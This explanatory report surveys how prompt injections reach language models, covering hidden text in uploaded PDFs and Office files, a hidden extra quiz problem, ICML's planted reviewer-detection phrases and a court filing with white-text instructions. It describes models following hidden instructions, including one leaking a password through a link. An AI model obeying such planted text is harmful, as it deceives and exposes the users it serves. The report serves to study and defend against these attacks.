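# How prompt injections are delivered: poisoned templates, hostile file uploads, watering holes and the limits of poisoning a knowledge base

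## What prompt injection is and how outside text reaches a model

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. That text can be in a web page, a CV or an email, and the damage ranges from a slanted summary to stolen files. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, trace the name to September 2022, when the software developer Simon Willison coined it by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs commands typed into a form field. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, recalls that his team at the company Preamble had already found the weakness and called it "command injection".

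However cleverly it is worded, a prompt injection does no harm unless a model reads it. Yet researchers have studied the wording of injections, and models' resistance to them, much more than they have studied how injections reach a model.

### How an application assembles a context

A language model responds to the text it is given, which is called its context. An application usually builds the context from the standing instructions of its operator (the business that runs it), the user's request, and any outside material the task requires.

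OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes a conversation with these models as a list of messages, each with a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person typing, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs the model has called. Before the model runs, software converts these messages into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

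Most outside text reaches a model through tool messages. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to browse, run code or send messages. It works in a loop in which the model writes a tool call, the software runs the tool and appends the result to the conversation, and the model runs again on the longer context. One request from a user can therefore pull in many pages that the user has never seen. Outside text also reaches models through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. A company chatbot that answers from the staff handbook typically uses RAG.

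OpenAI ranks the sources of text by authority, with its own fixed rules first, followed by system, developer and user messages in that order. Tool outputs and text quoted by a user have no authority by default. The model should treat an instruction inside a web page as information about the page, unless someone with higher authority has asked it to do what the page recommends. OpenAI concedes in the same document that its production models do not yet fully behave this way.

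### Why the ranking does not hold reliably

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score a CV against a job's requirements. The software pastes the CV in below its instructions, and if a candidate has hidden a line in the CV asking for approval, the model may act on it. Developers can prevent the equivalent attack on a database with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets a user's input as a command. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour the operator's instructions, or mark outside text as data. David C regards these measures as attempts to add a distinction that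 the underlying technology lacks, and he thinks a complete fix may never come.

That argument is about architecture, but a model could in principle still learn from training to follow the role labels. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether four open-weight models (models whose internals anyone can download) had learned to do so. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations and estimate which role the model has assigned to a piece of text. The training passages differed only in their role labels, so the probes could learn only how the labels affect the activations. The researchers then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. If the models assigned roles by label, the probes should have classified nearly all of this text as a tool's. But the style of the text outweighed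 the label, and the probes gave the text a 76 to 88% probability of being the user's and never more than a 20% probability of being a tool's.

The same probes predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a file, keeping the malicious command fixed and varying the text around it. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most. The probed models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to the largest commercial systems.

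Models also mishandle rank when nobody is attacking. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on harmless instructions that contradicted each other, such as an operator's line and a tool result asking for different styles of capitalisation. When two conflicting lines shared a message, models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either. When an operator's policy at the very start of the context conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model (a Chinese open-weight family) mostly followed the later lines. OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the policy when it was in the developer message and the model acted at all. How closely models follow rank thus varies a good deal with training. By the researchers' keyword count, fewer than 3% of the replies that followed one of the instructions mentioned any conflict, so a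 user would seldom learn of it.

The word "instructions" in the definition of prompt injection has to be read broadly, because some false statements also count. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that settles disputes in an online marketplace. A buyer's evidence includes the false statement that the authorised refund is $1,074.99, when the platform's record allows $899.99. The buyer gives no command, but Zhang and colleagues still count this as prompt injection because the buyer is trying to settle a question that the user assigned to the platform's record. If the user had asked only for the buyer's reasons, a lie about the damage would be misinformation. The distinction matters in practice because a defence that detects and removes suspicious text cut the success rate of attacks on the agent's objective to 2.4%, while false claims about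 the current state of affairs still succeeded 12.1% of the time.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types text into the application to get something its operator has forbidden. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in content the model reads, such as a file or web page, and the user is the victim. Brodt and colleagues point out that indirect injection scales without further effort from the attacker, since one poisoned page can affect every user whose application retrieves it.

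The indirect kind entered the literature in February 2023 with Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*. They listed several ways to deliver an injection. An attacker can leave it where a search will find it, send it by email to an assistant that processes the inbox, or trick a person into pasting it. Pasting makes trouble for any ranking of sources, because the attacker's text then arrives inside the user's own message. (OpenAI's recommendation for that case is that the model do the evident task and ask about the odd instruction.)

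Greshake and colleagues' best-known demonstrations used Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in the Edge browser. The researchers put instructions in a part of a page hidden from human visitors, and Bing Chat followed them. In one session, it got a tester playing a journalist to give a name, then offered a link that would have sent the name to the attacker. Instructions on the page could also get Bing Chat to act on requests that the filter would normally have blocked in the chat window. In a mock email application, the model forwarded the injection to the user's contacts.

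GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, was harder to steer. Instructions in a code comment could influence its suggestions, but the effect weakened considerably inside larger programs. Copilot's rules for choosing which snippets enter the context were undisclosed, so it was hard to judge how feasible the attack would be in practice. In the other demonstrations, the researchers had mostly supplied the hostile content themselves, and they tested Bing Chat on local pages to avoid planting anything on the public web. The demonstrations showed that models would follow such text, but left to later work the question of how often an attacker could get it to them.

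### Payloads, carriers and three older attacks

The payload of an attack is the injected instruction. The carrier is the file, page, message or software component that contains it. The delivery route is the sequence of events that brings the carrier into a model's context. In the recruitment example, the hidden line is the payload, the CV is the carrier, and the route runs from the candidate's application to the moment the software passes the CV to the model. McHugh, who takes the term "carrier" from malware, observes that a carrier has to look ordinary to people and also be relevant enough for the software that selects text to retrieve it, because the attack fails if the carrier is never retrieved.

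Many delivery routes are adapted from attacks that predate language models. In phishing, an attacker poses as someone trustworthy and uses a pretext, or lure, to get a person to open a file, click a link or hand over a password. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares prompt injection to phishing, with the model as the party deceived. The comparison is good for lay readers but hides the fact that some routes involve deceiving a person as well as the model. An attacker who wants somebody to upload a hostile file, for example, has to deceive both, and either deception can fail.

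In a watering hole attack, the attacker sets a trap in a place the victims already visit, so there is no need to persuade them to go there. The name comes from predators that wait where their prey drinks. In the older form, the attacker compromises a website, which then infects the intended victims' computers, often through a browser flaw. Greshake and colleagues imagined a version for language models, in which someone hunting for whistle-blowers or journalists plants an injection in a place that group is likely to visit. This version needs no browser flaw, because the model is exposed to the injection just by reading the page. The attacker doesn't always need to break into the site either, since many sites and code repositories let strangers post.

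In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker tampers with something before the victim obtains it from a trusted source. Classically this is a software component, which the victim installs willingly. Greshake and colleagues' Copilot test followed this pattern, with an altered package that a developer downloads and opens. They acknowledged that a malicious package could run its own code without an injection. However, automated tests would not detect an injection in a comment, so somebody would have to read the code to find it. Documents and templates can deliver an injection just as well as packages can, because an injection needs only text that the model will read.

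### The delivery chain

Whatever the route, an attack has to get through four steps. The attacker places the carrier, the carrier enters the context, the model follows the payload, and the resulting action has an effect. For the CV, that means the candidate submits it, the software passes the hidden line to the model along with the visible text, the model raises the score, and a recruiter acts on the score. No step can happen without the ones before it, so the probability of overall success is a product, in which the vertical bar means "given":

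$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{placed}) \times P(\text{in context} \mid \text{placed}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{in context}) \times P(\text{effect} \mid \text{followed})$$

The formula works even if the steps are not independent, but each factor must come from the cases that passed the previous step. This is a problem when the factors come from different studies. For instance, text reworked to rank well in a search might be worse at steering the model that reads it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on the notes that assistants keep between sessions, applies the same arithmetic within a single experiment. Its end-to-end rate combines the share of attempts that plant a false memory, the share of planted memories that the system later retrieves, and the share of retrieved memories that the assistant uses. Attempts that fail at the start stay in the denominator and count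 as zero.

Most laboratory tests measure only the third factor. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that most earlier evaluations assumed the malicious text was already in the model's context. In some, the user asked about the latest email, which was the hostile one. Others searched a collection with a single malicious text in it, or required the user's question to contain special trigger words.

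Researchers often make the same choice in newer tests, and several say so openly. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker who does not know the user's task cannot ensure that the agent reaches the relevant decision, so they pair every attack with a task that does reach it. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security-testing company Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent runs, each from the point where the injection sits. Its testers required that arbitrary malicious actors could plausibly reach that point, so they judged the first factor but did not measure it. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) starts measuring at the first step whose context contains the injected tool output.

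These tests usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's intended outcome occurs. When that outcome is a completed action, the rate also partly reflects the fourth factor, though in a simulated setting where no bank or colleague can step in. Agents can engage with an attack far more often than they complete it. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, agents engaged with malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of cases but met the attacker's objective in only 17.1%. Those averages combine models with very different results. The older GPT-4o engaged with 83.3% of the pop-ups, while GPT-6.1 Sol never exceeded 5.4% on any of the four kinds of attack built into the web environment, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never exceeded 2.3%. Attacks that the benchmark classes as direct prompt injection still succeeded about a third of the time against both newer models.

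A company therefore cannot use the success rate from such a test alone to estimate how likely it is to suffer an attack. It also needs the first two factors, which depend heavily on the route. Few people can alter a company's standard contract, but that contract may reach the company's model every day, while a web page that anyone could put up may never reach it. Routes also differ in who must act once the attacker has prepared the carrier.

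| Delivery route | What carries the payload | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile upload | A file such as a CV, report or spreadsheet | A person uploads the file, usually because of a lure |
| Reused document | A template, form or shared document | Someone reuses the document and gives the result to a model |
| Watering hole | A web page or public repository | An agent visits the page or repository during a task |
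| Third-party add-on | A tool, instruction file or prompt template | A user or developer installs or copies it |
| Poisoned knowledge base | A document in a searchable collection | A user asks a question for which the search selects the planted passage |

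## How an uploaded file becomes model input

When a person uploads a file to a chat assistant, software converts it before the model reads it. The conversion determines whether a payload in the file gets into the context, the second step of the delivery chain. It can also give the model a different document from the one the person saw.

### From upload to context

A service can extract the file's text, make an image of each page for a model that reads images, or let the model run programs that inspect the file. The choice depends first on the file type. OpenAI's developer guide *File inputs* explains that a model receives both the text and the page images of a PDF, but only the text of a Word or PowerPoint file. For spreadsheets, OpenAI's service reads up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a summary written by a model. Anthropic's guide for Claude, *PDF support*, also describes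 sending a PDF's text together with an image of every page.

Consumer apps have their own rules for PDFs. According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, the Claude app reads text and pictures in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only the text of longer ones. According to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, ChatGPT reads both in a PDF attached to a chat, but may leave out the pictures in one saved in a project. ChatGPT used to discard the images in PDFs on every plan except Enterprise, according to an earlier version of that page, OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ*.

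A long file may not fit in the context. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, only the first 110,000 tokens of a single document can go into the context, and the rest goes only into a search index for RAG. A payload near the end of a very long report would therefore reach the model only if a search retrieved that passage.

Extraction also removes most of the formatting. On the page, a reader can tell the body of a contract from a comment in the margin, but in extracted text one may follow the other without a break. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) points out that extraction can discard the position, font and drawing settings of each piece of text. Those details are often the only evidence that a line was hidden on the page.

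Finally, the software joins the file's text to the user's request. Vendors document this step poorly. One developer, posting on OpenAI's forum under *Responses API now has expanded file input types*, reported that in tests the API seemed to append the text of non-PDF files to the user's own text without even a file name. If so, the model's input has little to show that a file is involved, and the attacker's words arrive inside the user's message, as if the user had pasted them. This is an outside developer's inference, not a description by OpenAI.

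### Plain instructions in Word files

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-in-Content Attacks*, tested what chat services do when an uploaded file contains an instruction. They made Word files of harmless text with one instruction in the middle, where a user is less likely to notice it. They didn't use formatting to hide the instruction, but they worded it to look like a message from the system. They then uploaded the files to seven services through their ordinary websites and made a routine request, such as for a summary.

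The four payloads were instructions to refuse the task and blame a fault in the file, to reply with an irrelevant sentence, to send the user to a website instead of summarising, and to describe the document as worthless. Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi followed all four. Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored the first two and followed the others, while Perplexity followed only the last. Claude Sonnet 4 and ChatGPT 4o ignored all four.

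Disparagement was the most successful aim, working on five of the seven services. This may be because writing an unfavourable summary departs least from the user's request for a summary.

In another experiment, the researchers typed a password into a conversation with Grok 3 before uploading a file. An instruction in the file got Grok 3 to put the password into a web link and recommend that the user visit it. Clicking the link would have sent the password to whoever ran the site.

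These results are limited. Lian and colleagues give a single verdict for each service and payload without reporting the number of trials. They noticed that Kimi's responses varied when they repeated the same test, so a service may have passed by chance. They tried one simple payload per aim and expected that small changes to suit a particular model would work better. Every test was a single exchange, and the vendors have since replaced the models. The verdicts also don't show whether a service passed because it removed the instruction during conversion or because its model ignored it.

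### Two views of the same document

Lian and colleagues' instructions were visible to anyone who read the whole file. An attacker can hide instructions better in a file that looks clean on the page but contains them in its extracted text. Two sets of tests from 2026 measured how often such files work, using false content instead of instructions.

A PDF stores the information for drawing letters separately from the information about which characters they represent. This separation lets people search a document, copy from it or have it read aloud, but the PDF standard doesn't require the two to agree. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, confirmed 25 places where they can differ. In some, the extracted words differ from the words on the page. In others, the page contains text that no viewer displays, the extractor reads columns in the wrong order, or it misinterprets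 an incomplete font. All 16 PDF-processing programs they tested were vulnerable to at least nine of the 25.

Liu and Ming then wrote one-page documents containing a false claim or answer that no viewer displayed, and submitted them to seven commercial models through the developers' interfaces. Each model repeated the false content for at least 12 of the 25 discrepancies, and GPT-5.4 did so for 21. They counted a discrepancy if it worked in at least one of ten attempts. This is a generous criterion, but the great majority of those that worked at all did so at least eight times. They also ran 1,260 controls with the discrepancies removed, and the false content never appeared.

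Since the model didn't have to obey anything, these figures come close to measuring the second factor alone. They mostly reflect the software that processes the file before it reaches the model. Three Anthropic models of very different ability repeated the false content for the same 15 discrepancies. GPT-5.4's count fell from 21 to 17 when the researchers used it through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Gemini 3's count was 12 through the developers' interface and zero in the web chat, but the web chat count rose to 21 when Liu and Ming padded the file to 120 pages. They infer that the web chat reads short PDFs as images and switches to text for long ones, without notifying the user.

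Office files have similar discrepancies, plus some that PDFs lack. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) examined ten widely used extraction programs. It found 19 kinds of content that are hidden in the normal view but that at least one program extracted, and 12 that are visible but that at least one program dropped. Programs can also ignore display rules. A spreadsheet set to show figures in thousands displays a cell containing 1,000,000 as $1,000, but six of the seven spreadsheet extractors passed on 1,000,000.

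Li built five documents around such discrepancies and in October 2026 gave each one to four chat assistants and four coding agents, ten times per system. With an ordinary request and no embedded instruction, the documents misled the systems in 64% of 400 trials. Gemini accepted the attacker's version every time, Claude 80% of the time and ChatGPT 40%. These percentages describe only five documents and are not estimates for Office files in general. Even the successors of the two services that ignored every instruction in Lian and colleagues' test were often misled, so resisting instructions in a file does not keep a system from accepting what the file appears to contain.

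Error rates depended heavily on how the product read the file. Google's coding agent Antigravity, which unpacked the files and inspected their parts, gave the wrong reading in 22% of trials, while Google's chat assistant did so in all of them. In Notion, a document application that lets users choose the model, Li found that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked from extracted text alone and gave the wrong reading every time. Grok 4.6, which also looked at an image of the rendered page, never gave the wrong reading.

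Converting a file can also change what the model receives. OpenAI's developer guide recommends turning a Word file into a PDF when its charts matter, because the model then receives page images as well as text. So an instruction inside a picture could reach the model from the PDF but would not from the Word file. A company that tests a document in one format on one product therefore learns little about the same document in another format or product.

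### A sixth question on a five-question quiz

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tested newer assistants with instructions that were in a file's extractable text but not visible on the page. He prepared two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical when printed, with five problems and an optional challenge. The second version's extractable text also included a question about the AI system's provider and version, a request involving a cryptographic signature, a line from the film *The Shining*, and an ordinary sixth problem (a quadratic equation). Howard gave each version to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

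Both assistants ignored the odd requests but solved the sixth problem correctly. Neither included a sixth problem in its answer sheet for the clean version. Both also noticed the discrepancy. Claude noted on its answer sheet that the problem was in the PDF's text but not on the printed page, and that it was included for completeness. Codex noted that it treated embedded messages to AI systems as content, not instructions, but its sheet also included the solution to the sixth problem, which only an AI system would have found.

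Howard ran each assistant once on each version, so the four answer sheets can't establish a failure rate. He also had no control over how either product processed the PDF. But the experiment is a clear example of a problem that tests with crude payloads miss.

A model can reject a request for a signature on its wording alone, because a signature doesn't belong in an answer sheet. The quadratic is harder to reject because it is the kind of problem the user asked the assistant to solve, and a filter for malicious language would find nothing in it. Ranking sources by authority doesn't resolve this either, because the user, who has authority, told the assistant to follow the quiz's instructions. The only problem with the quadratic is that it wasn't on the printed page, and whether that matters depends on what the user meant by "the quiz". Most teachers would presumably mean the printed version.

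Invisible text is common in ordinary files, so a model shouldn't ignore all of it. In a sample of 2,229 public Office files, Li found speaker notes in 71% of the presentations and hidden text in 7% of the Word documents. Someone who uploads a slide deck and asks for a summary may well want the notes included.

Claude was arguably sensible to solve the problem and disclose where it came from. That works as long as a person reads the disclosure. If the file were a list of invoices and the agent could pay them, an extra invoice would cost money before anyone read the disclosure.

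Some real attempts to manipulate screening models use hidden text that contains no commands. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reproduces examples from CVs, including a certification, a long list of skills, a description of experience as a data engineer and requirements copied from a job advertisement. Each would look normal in the visible part of a CV, so if a model received only the extracted text, nothing would mark the hidden part as suspicious.

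### Defences that work on the file

The most direct defence is to compare the page with the extracted text. A full comparison involves rendering every page and reading it back with optical character recognition, which took over 20 seconds per file when Liu and Ming tried it on academic PDFs. They also wrote a scanner that looks for the structures behind their 25 discrepancies and takes less than 0.3 seconds. However, it raised high-confidence alarms about fonts in 6.8% of the academic papers, and all 30 font alarms they checked by hand were harmless. They therefore recommend using the scanner to choose which files need a full comparison, not to block files.

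For Office documents, Li's program Prism uses the rules of the file format to work out what a person would see, and gives the model only that. It takes about half a millisecond per file. On 28 further doctored documents, three current models answered wrongly all 84 times when given the output of ordinary extraction, and never when given Prism's version. But the format's rules don't fix the reading order of text boxes on a slide, so almost every presentation needs a second check, in which two programs render the file and a model reads the images. This check takes about 12 seconds. An attacker could also try to steer the model that reads the images by putting a payload in visible text, a risk Li leaves to future work.

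Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise hidden injections, which works much better if it can inspect the PDF before text is extracted. Thienpreecha and Subramanian generated 29,322 PDFs, a third of them containing injections, and held back 2,919 for testing. Meta's PromptGuard classifier, which received only the extracted text, caught about 25% of the injected files. A detector that used both the text and the PDF's internal structure caught 971 of the 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 clean ones.

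All of these were one-page documents from a known generator, which makes detection easier than it would be in an office. One text-only classifier got a perfect score, but partly by learning phrases the generator had left behind. In a test on payloads encoded as acrostics, a type of attack left out of the training data, the better detector scored the injected file above the clean version only 42% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

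Flattening a file means converting its pages to images and discarding the text. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest protection against discrepancies in the text, provided the service does it every time. However, Li estimates that having a model read page images costs roughly a hundred times as much as extracting text, which might explain why Gemini's web chat changed its behaviour on long files. When a service sends page images alongside the extracted text, as the OpenAI and Anthropic guides describe, the model still receives any hidden text, so this is not flattening. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated false content for 15 of the 25 discrepancies through Anthropic's own interface.

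Stripping invisible content takes fewer resources, but existing filters are inconsistent. OpenDataLoader, a PDF tool with built-in filters against hidden prompts, passed on the attacker's version for 11 of Liu and Ming's 25 discrepancies. Kimi's service seemed to remove most standalone hidden paragraphs, but it often missed hidden text when it was only a few characters attached to a visible line. No such filter can help when the attacker hides nothing and only changes the order of the words or how a number displays. A stricter filter would also delete the speaker notes that some users want.

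Lian and colleagues recommend labelling instead, so that the model can distinguish the operator's instructions, the user's request and the file's text. This would at least stop file text from arriving unmarked in the user's message. But Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage can outweigh its label, and Howard's two assistants solved the extra problem even though they knew where it came from. A label that only identifies the file is too coarse for that case. Prism can also run as a checker that reports which extracted passages a reader would not have seen, and an application could use that report to ask the user before acting.

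An instruction in plain view gets past all of these measures, because flattening and stripping leave it in place and the visible page matches the extracted text. Lian and colleagues' Word files contained instructions of this kind. The user could have caught the instruction by reading the file, but people often upload a document so that they don't have to read it, and in automated CV screening, no one may read the file before the model scores it. To defend against such files, a company has to rely on the model's training and on limits to what the model can do.

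## Lures that get people to upload a hostile file

A hostile file reaches a model only if a person receives it, decides to use an assistant on it and types a request. The attacker can't do any of this for them, so the attacker uses a lure to influence the decision. If the person decides against using an assistant, the attack ends before any software converts the file.

The lure can be much weaker than in ordinary phishing. A phishing email has to get people to do something they would otherwise avoid, like typing a password into an unfamiliar page, whereas uploading a long report and asking for a summary is normal office work. The usual advice about dangerous attachments concerns files that run programs rather than text. The attacker may not even have to lie about the file, since a CV that contains a payload can otherwise be accurate.

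Pretexts differ mainly in how much persuasion they need. A file that the recipient must process as part of a job needs almost none. Recruiters have to read CVs and courts have to read filings, and a heavy workload gives both a reason to use an assistant. A shared file that looks official, such as a company policy, relies on the victim's trust in an employer or colleague. A useful download, such as a market report, works only if the victim wants it and then decides to upload it. People also upload instruction files for agents, but those work more like software add-ons. The last pretext is a link that opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in, so the victim clicks the link instead of uploading a file.

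### Hidden instructions in conference papers

The best field measurement of this route comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), whose organisers planted the instructions themselves. ICML received 24,661 papers for its 2026 meeting and had nearly 18,000 reviewers. Many were authors who had to review other papers in return for submitting their own.

ICML assigned most reviewers to one of two policies. The conservative policy prohibited any use of a language model. The permissive policy let reviewers use one to understand a paper and polish their own prose, but not to judge the paper. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues stress in the organisers' account, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), that everyone under the conservative policy had either asked for it or said that either policy was fine.

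The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then added invisible text to the paper's PDF instructing any model that wrote a review to include both phrases. They searched each review for its paper's two phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had only commented on the hidden text.

They found both phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include several of the organisers, puts the figure at around 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the conservative policy. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, which belonged to 398 of the reviewers. The other 108 reviewers were not reviewing in return for a paper still under consideration. ICML also removed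 51 people from the reviewer pool because the search had flagged more than half of their reviews.

The same search flagged about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews written under the permissive policy, and ICML took no action over those. Kim and colleagues write that the hidden instructions were in papers under the conservative policy, while Agarwal and colleagues write that the organisers marked every submission. The matches among permissive reviews fit Agarwal and colleagues' account, since reviewers under that policy saw only papers whose authors had agreed to permissive reviewing.

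### How the detection method works

The organisers took the method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which tested three kinds of marker: a set opening for the review, an obscure technical term and a fake citation. The researchers hid an instruction at the end of papers from an earlier conference, asked four models to review them, and counted how often the marker appeared. With ordinary hidden text, the fake citation appeared in 98.6% of reviews on average. The technical term was less reliable, and OpenAI's o1-mini included it only 45% of the time.

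The hiding method also made a large difference. When Rao and colleagues used an unreadable font to hide the fake-citation instruction, o1-mini complied every time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 3% of the time. Gemini had complied every time with ordinary hidden text, so the most likely explanation is that its software never extracted the words in the unreadable font. The instruction's position also mattered. GPT-4o included the set opening in 80% of reviews when the instruction was at the end of the paper and 21% when it was on the seventh page.

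Rao and colleagues also tested two precautions a reviewer might take. When a second model paraphrased the review, the set opening always disappeared, but 94 to 100% of the fake citations remained. When asked whether a paper contained hidden text that would influence a review, GPT-4o identified the instruction in 3 to 19% of cases, depending on the marker. In some of those cases, it still included the marker when it was then asked for a review.

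A conference that intends to punish people has to be sure that an innocent reviewer could not produce the marker by chance. Rao and colleagues get this assurance from the random draw. Suppose that a human-written review happens to contain $k$ phrases from a list $W$. The organisers chose the paper's phrase without regard to the review, so

$$P(\text{false match}) = \frac{k}{|W|}$$

whatever the reviewer's style. The risk adds up over a large conference. If 53,000 human reviews each contained one phrase from a list of 170,000, a search for a single phrase per paper would produce about 0.3 false matches on average (53,000 / 170,000). ICML required two phrases, and Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the probability of even one false match among all the conservative-policy reviews was 0.0001. The 795 are therefore very unlikely to include mistakes of this kind.

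### Why 795 is a minimum

A review was counted only if the reviewer gave the PDF to a model, the software passed on the hidden text, the model included both phrases, and the reviewer left both in the submitted review. A reviewer who uploaded the paper to ask what a theorem meant, then wrote the review unaided, would not be counted. Agarwal and colleagues say that the method may catch only some of the most careless use. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), which applies the idea to students' homework, likewise notes that a missing marker does not prove that a person did the work.

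One of the losses can be estimated. Shortly before the submission deadline, the organisers tested current models and found that most followed the instruction over 80% of the time. Let $N$ be the number of reviews that a model wrote from a marked PDF, $c$ the share in which the model included both phrases, and $r$ the share of those in which both phrases survived the reviewer's editing. Then

$$795 = N \times c \times r, \qquad N = \frac{795}{0.8 \times 1} \approx 994$$

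if $c$ is 0.8 and nobody edited out a phrase. That is about 1.9% of the conservative-policy reviews.

The 80% figure is a minimum for most models, so 994 is too high if reviewers used only those models. But some models did worse, and nobody knows which ones the reviewers used. The reviewers' requests may also have differed from the organisers' test requests. The value of $r$ is a guess. If half of the marked reviews lost a phrase in editing, $N$ would be about 1,990. $N$ counts only reviews that a model wrote, so it excludes papers uploaded for any other reason.

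Those other reasons were probably more common. In July 2026, Kim and colleagues surveyed people who had worked on the conference, and 165 of the 732 conservative-policy reviewers who responded (22.5%) admitted using a model. ICML caught 506 of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under that policy, or between 4 and 5%. The survey found a higher share even though it excluded the people ICML had caught. The 22.5% isn't an upload rate, because a reviewer can paste in a paragraph of their own for polishing without uploading the paper. The respondents were also a small and unusually diligent group.

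The search almost certainly missed most uploads. It flagged only 2.9% of reviews under the permissive policy, where 91.5% of surveyed reviewers reported using a model. Two-thirds of all the model users in the survey had used one to understand the paper. Some reviewers will have pasted in excerpts or used a model on only one of their papers, which would explain part of the gap.

A real attacker usually needs less than ICML did. A payload that slants a summary works if the reader believes the summary, even if they copy none of it. But ICML's instruction was unusually harmless. A model that will add two phrases to a review may refuse to send a file to a stranger, so the 80% compliance rate doesn't carry over to more harmful instructions. ICML was also well placed to deliver the files, because reviewers had to get the papers from the conference. An author could reach only the few reviewers assigned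 to their paper.

### When reviewers find the text

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), another large machine-learning meeting, used hidden instructions later in 2026. It let reviewers use chatbots for background research but banned them from uploading papers, because that breaches confidentiality. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the ICML team shared its method with the NeurIPS organisers.

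This time some reviewers noticed the hidden text. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover with eight papers to review, sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, and the conversion made some of the text visible. He assumed the authors had planted it to get a good review from a model, as some researchers have tried to do elsewhere. He rejected the first paper, but withdrew his objection after he found hidden text in a second paper and saw a discussion of it on Reddit. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing, and in the copy of her own paper that NeurIPS had prepared for reviewers.

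Auer's mistake was reasonable, because an organiser's trap looks just like an author's attack, but an innocent author would have suffered for it. The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that it was replying to reviewers who noticed the text and asking them not to penalise the papers, which helps only the authors whose reviewers contact the committee.

Reviewers also objected on principle. Auer argued that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the relationship reviewing depends on, and Atito thought the conferences were blaming reviewers for larger problems. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and co-wrote the paper behind the method, reported "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot. Both reactions are plausible, since they may come from different people.

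### Hidden text in court filings

Courts and lawyers also have to process what other people send them, and some litigants have tried to exploit this. On July 24, 2026, a plaintiff representing himself in a Connecticut court filed a motion containing tiny white text that told any AI model to agree with the filing and help reverse an earlier ruling against him. The law firm Harris Beach Murtha's analysis, *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), reports that the judge, Walter Spader, noticed odd stretches of white space while reading the file on paper, looked more closely and found the text.

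Koebler (2026) reports in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* that Spader said his court does not use AI to process documents, so the attempt had no chance of influencing the court's own software. Harris Beach Murtha sees opposing lawyers as a more realistic target, because law firms now routinely run incoming documents through a model. Nobody has reported that the defendant's lawyers did so here, or that a model followed the instruction.

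Spader ordered the plaintiff to explain himself and warned him about hidden text. The plaintiff then hid jokes in later filings and told the court that the original instruction had been an audit of its AI systems. On August 6, Spader took away his right to file electronically, so he must now file every document on paper at the clerk's office. The case continues. Spader could find no earlier American decision on the practice and turned to one from Brazil. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports that a labour court there had fined lawyers for the same thing earlier in the year.

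The sanction points to a weakness of this pretext for the attacker. Litigants, job candidates and authors have to give their names for the file to help them, and the file stays on record as evidence, so they can be punished in ways that an anonymous phisher can't. But that deters only people who expect someone to look. Spader found the text because it affected the layout, and he might not have noticed a better-hidden instruction.

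### Shared documents, emails and summary buttons

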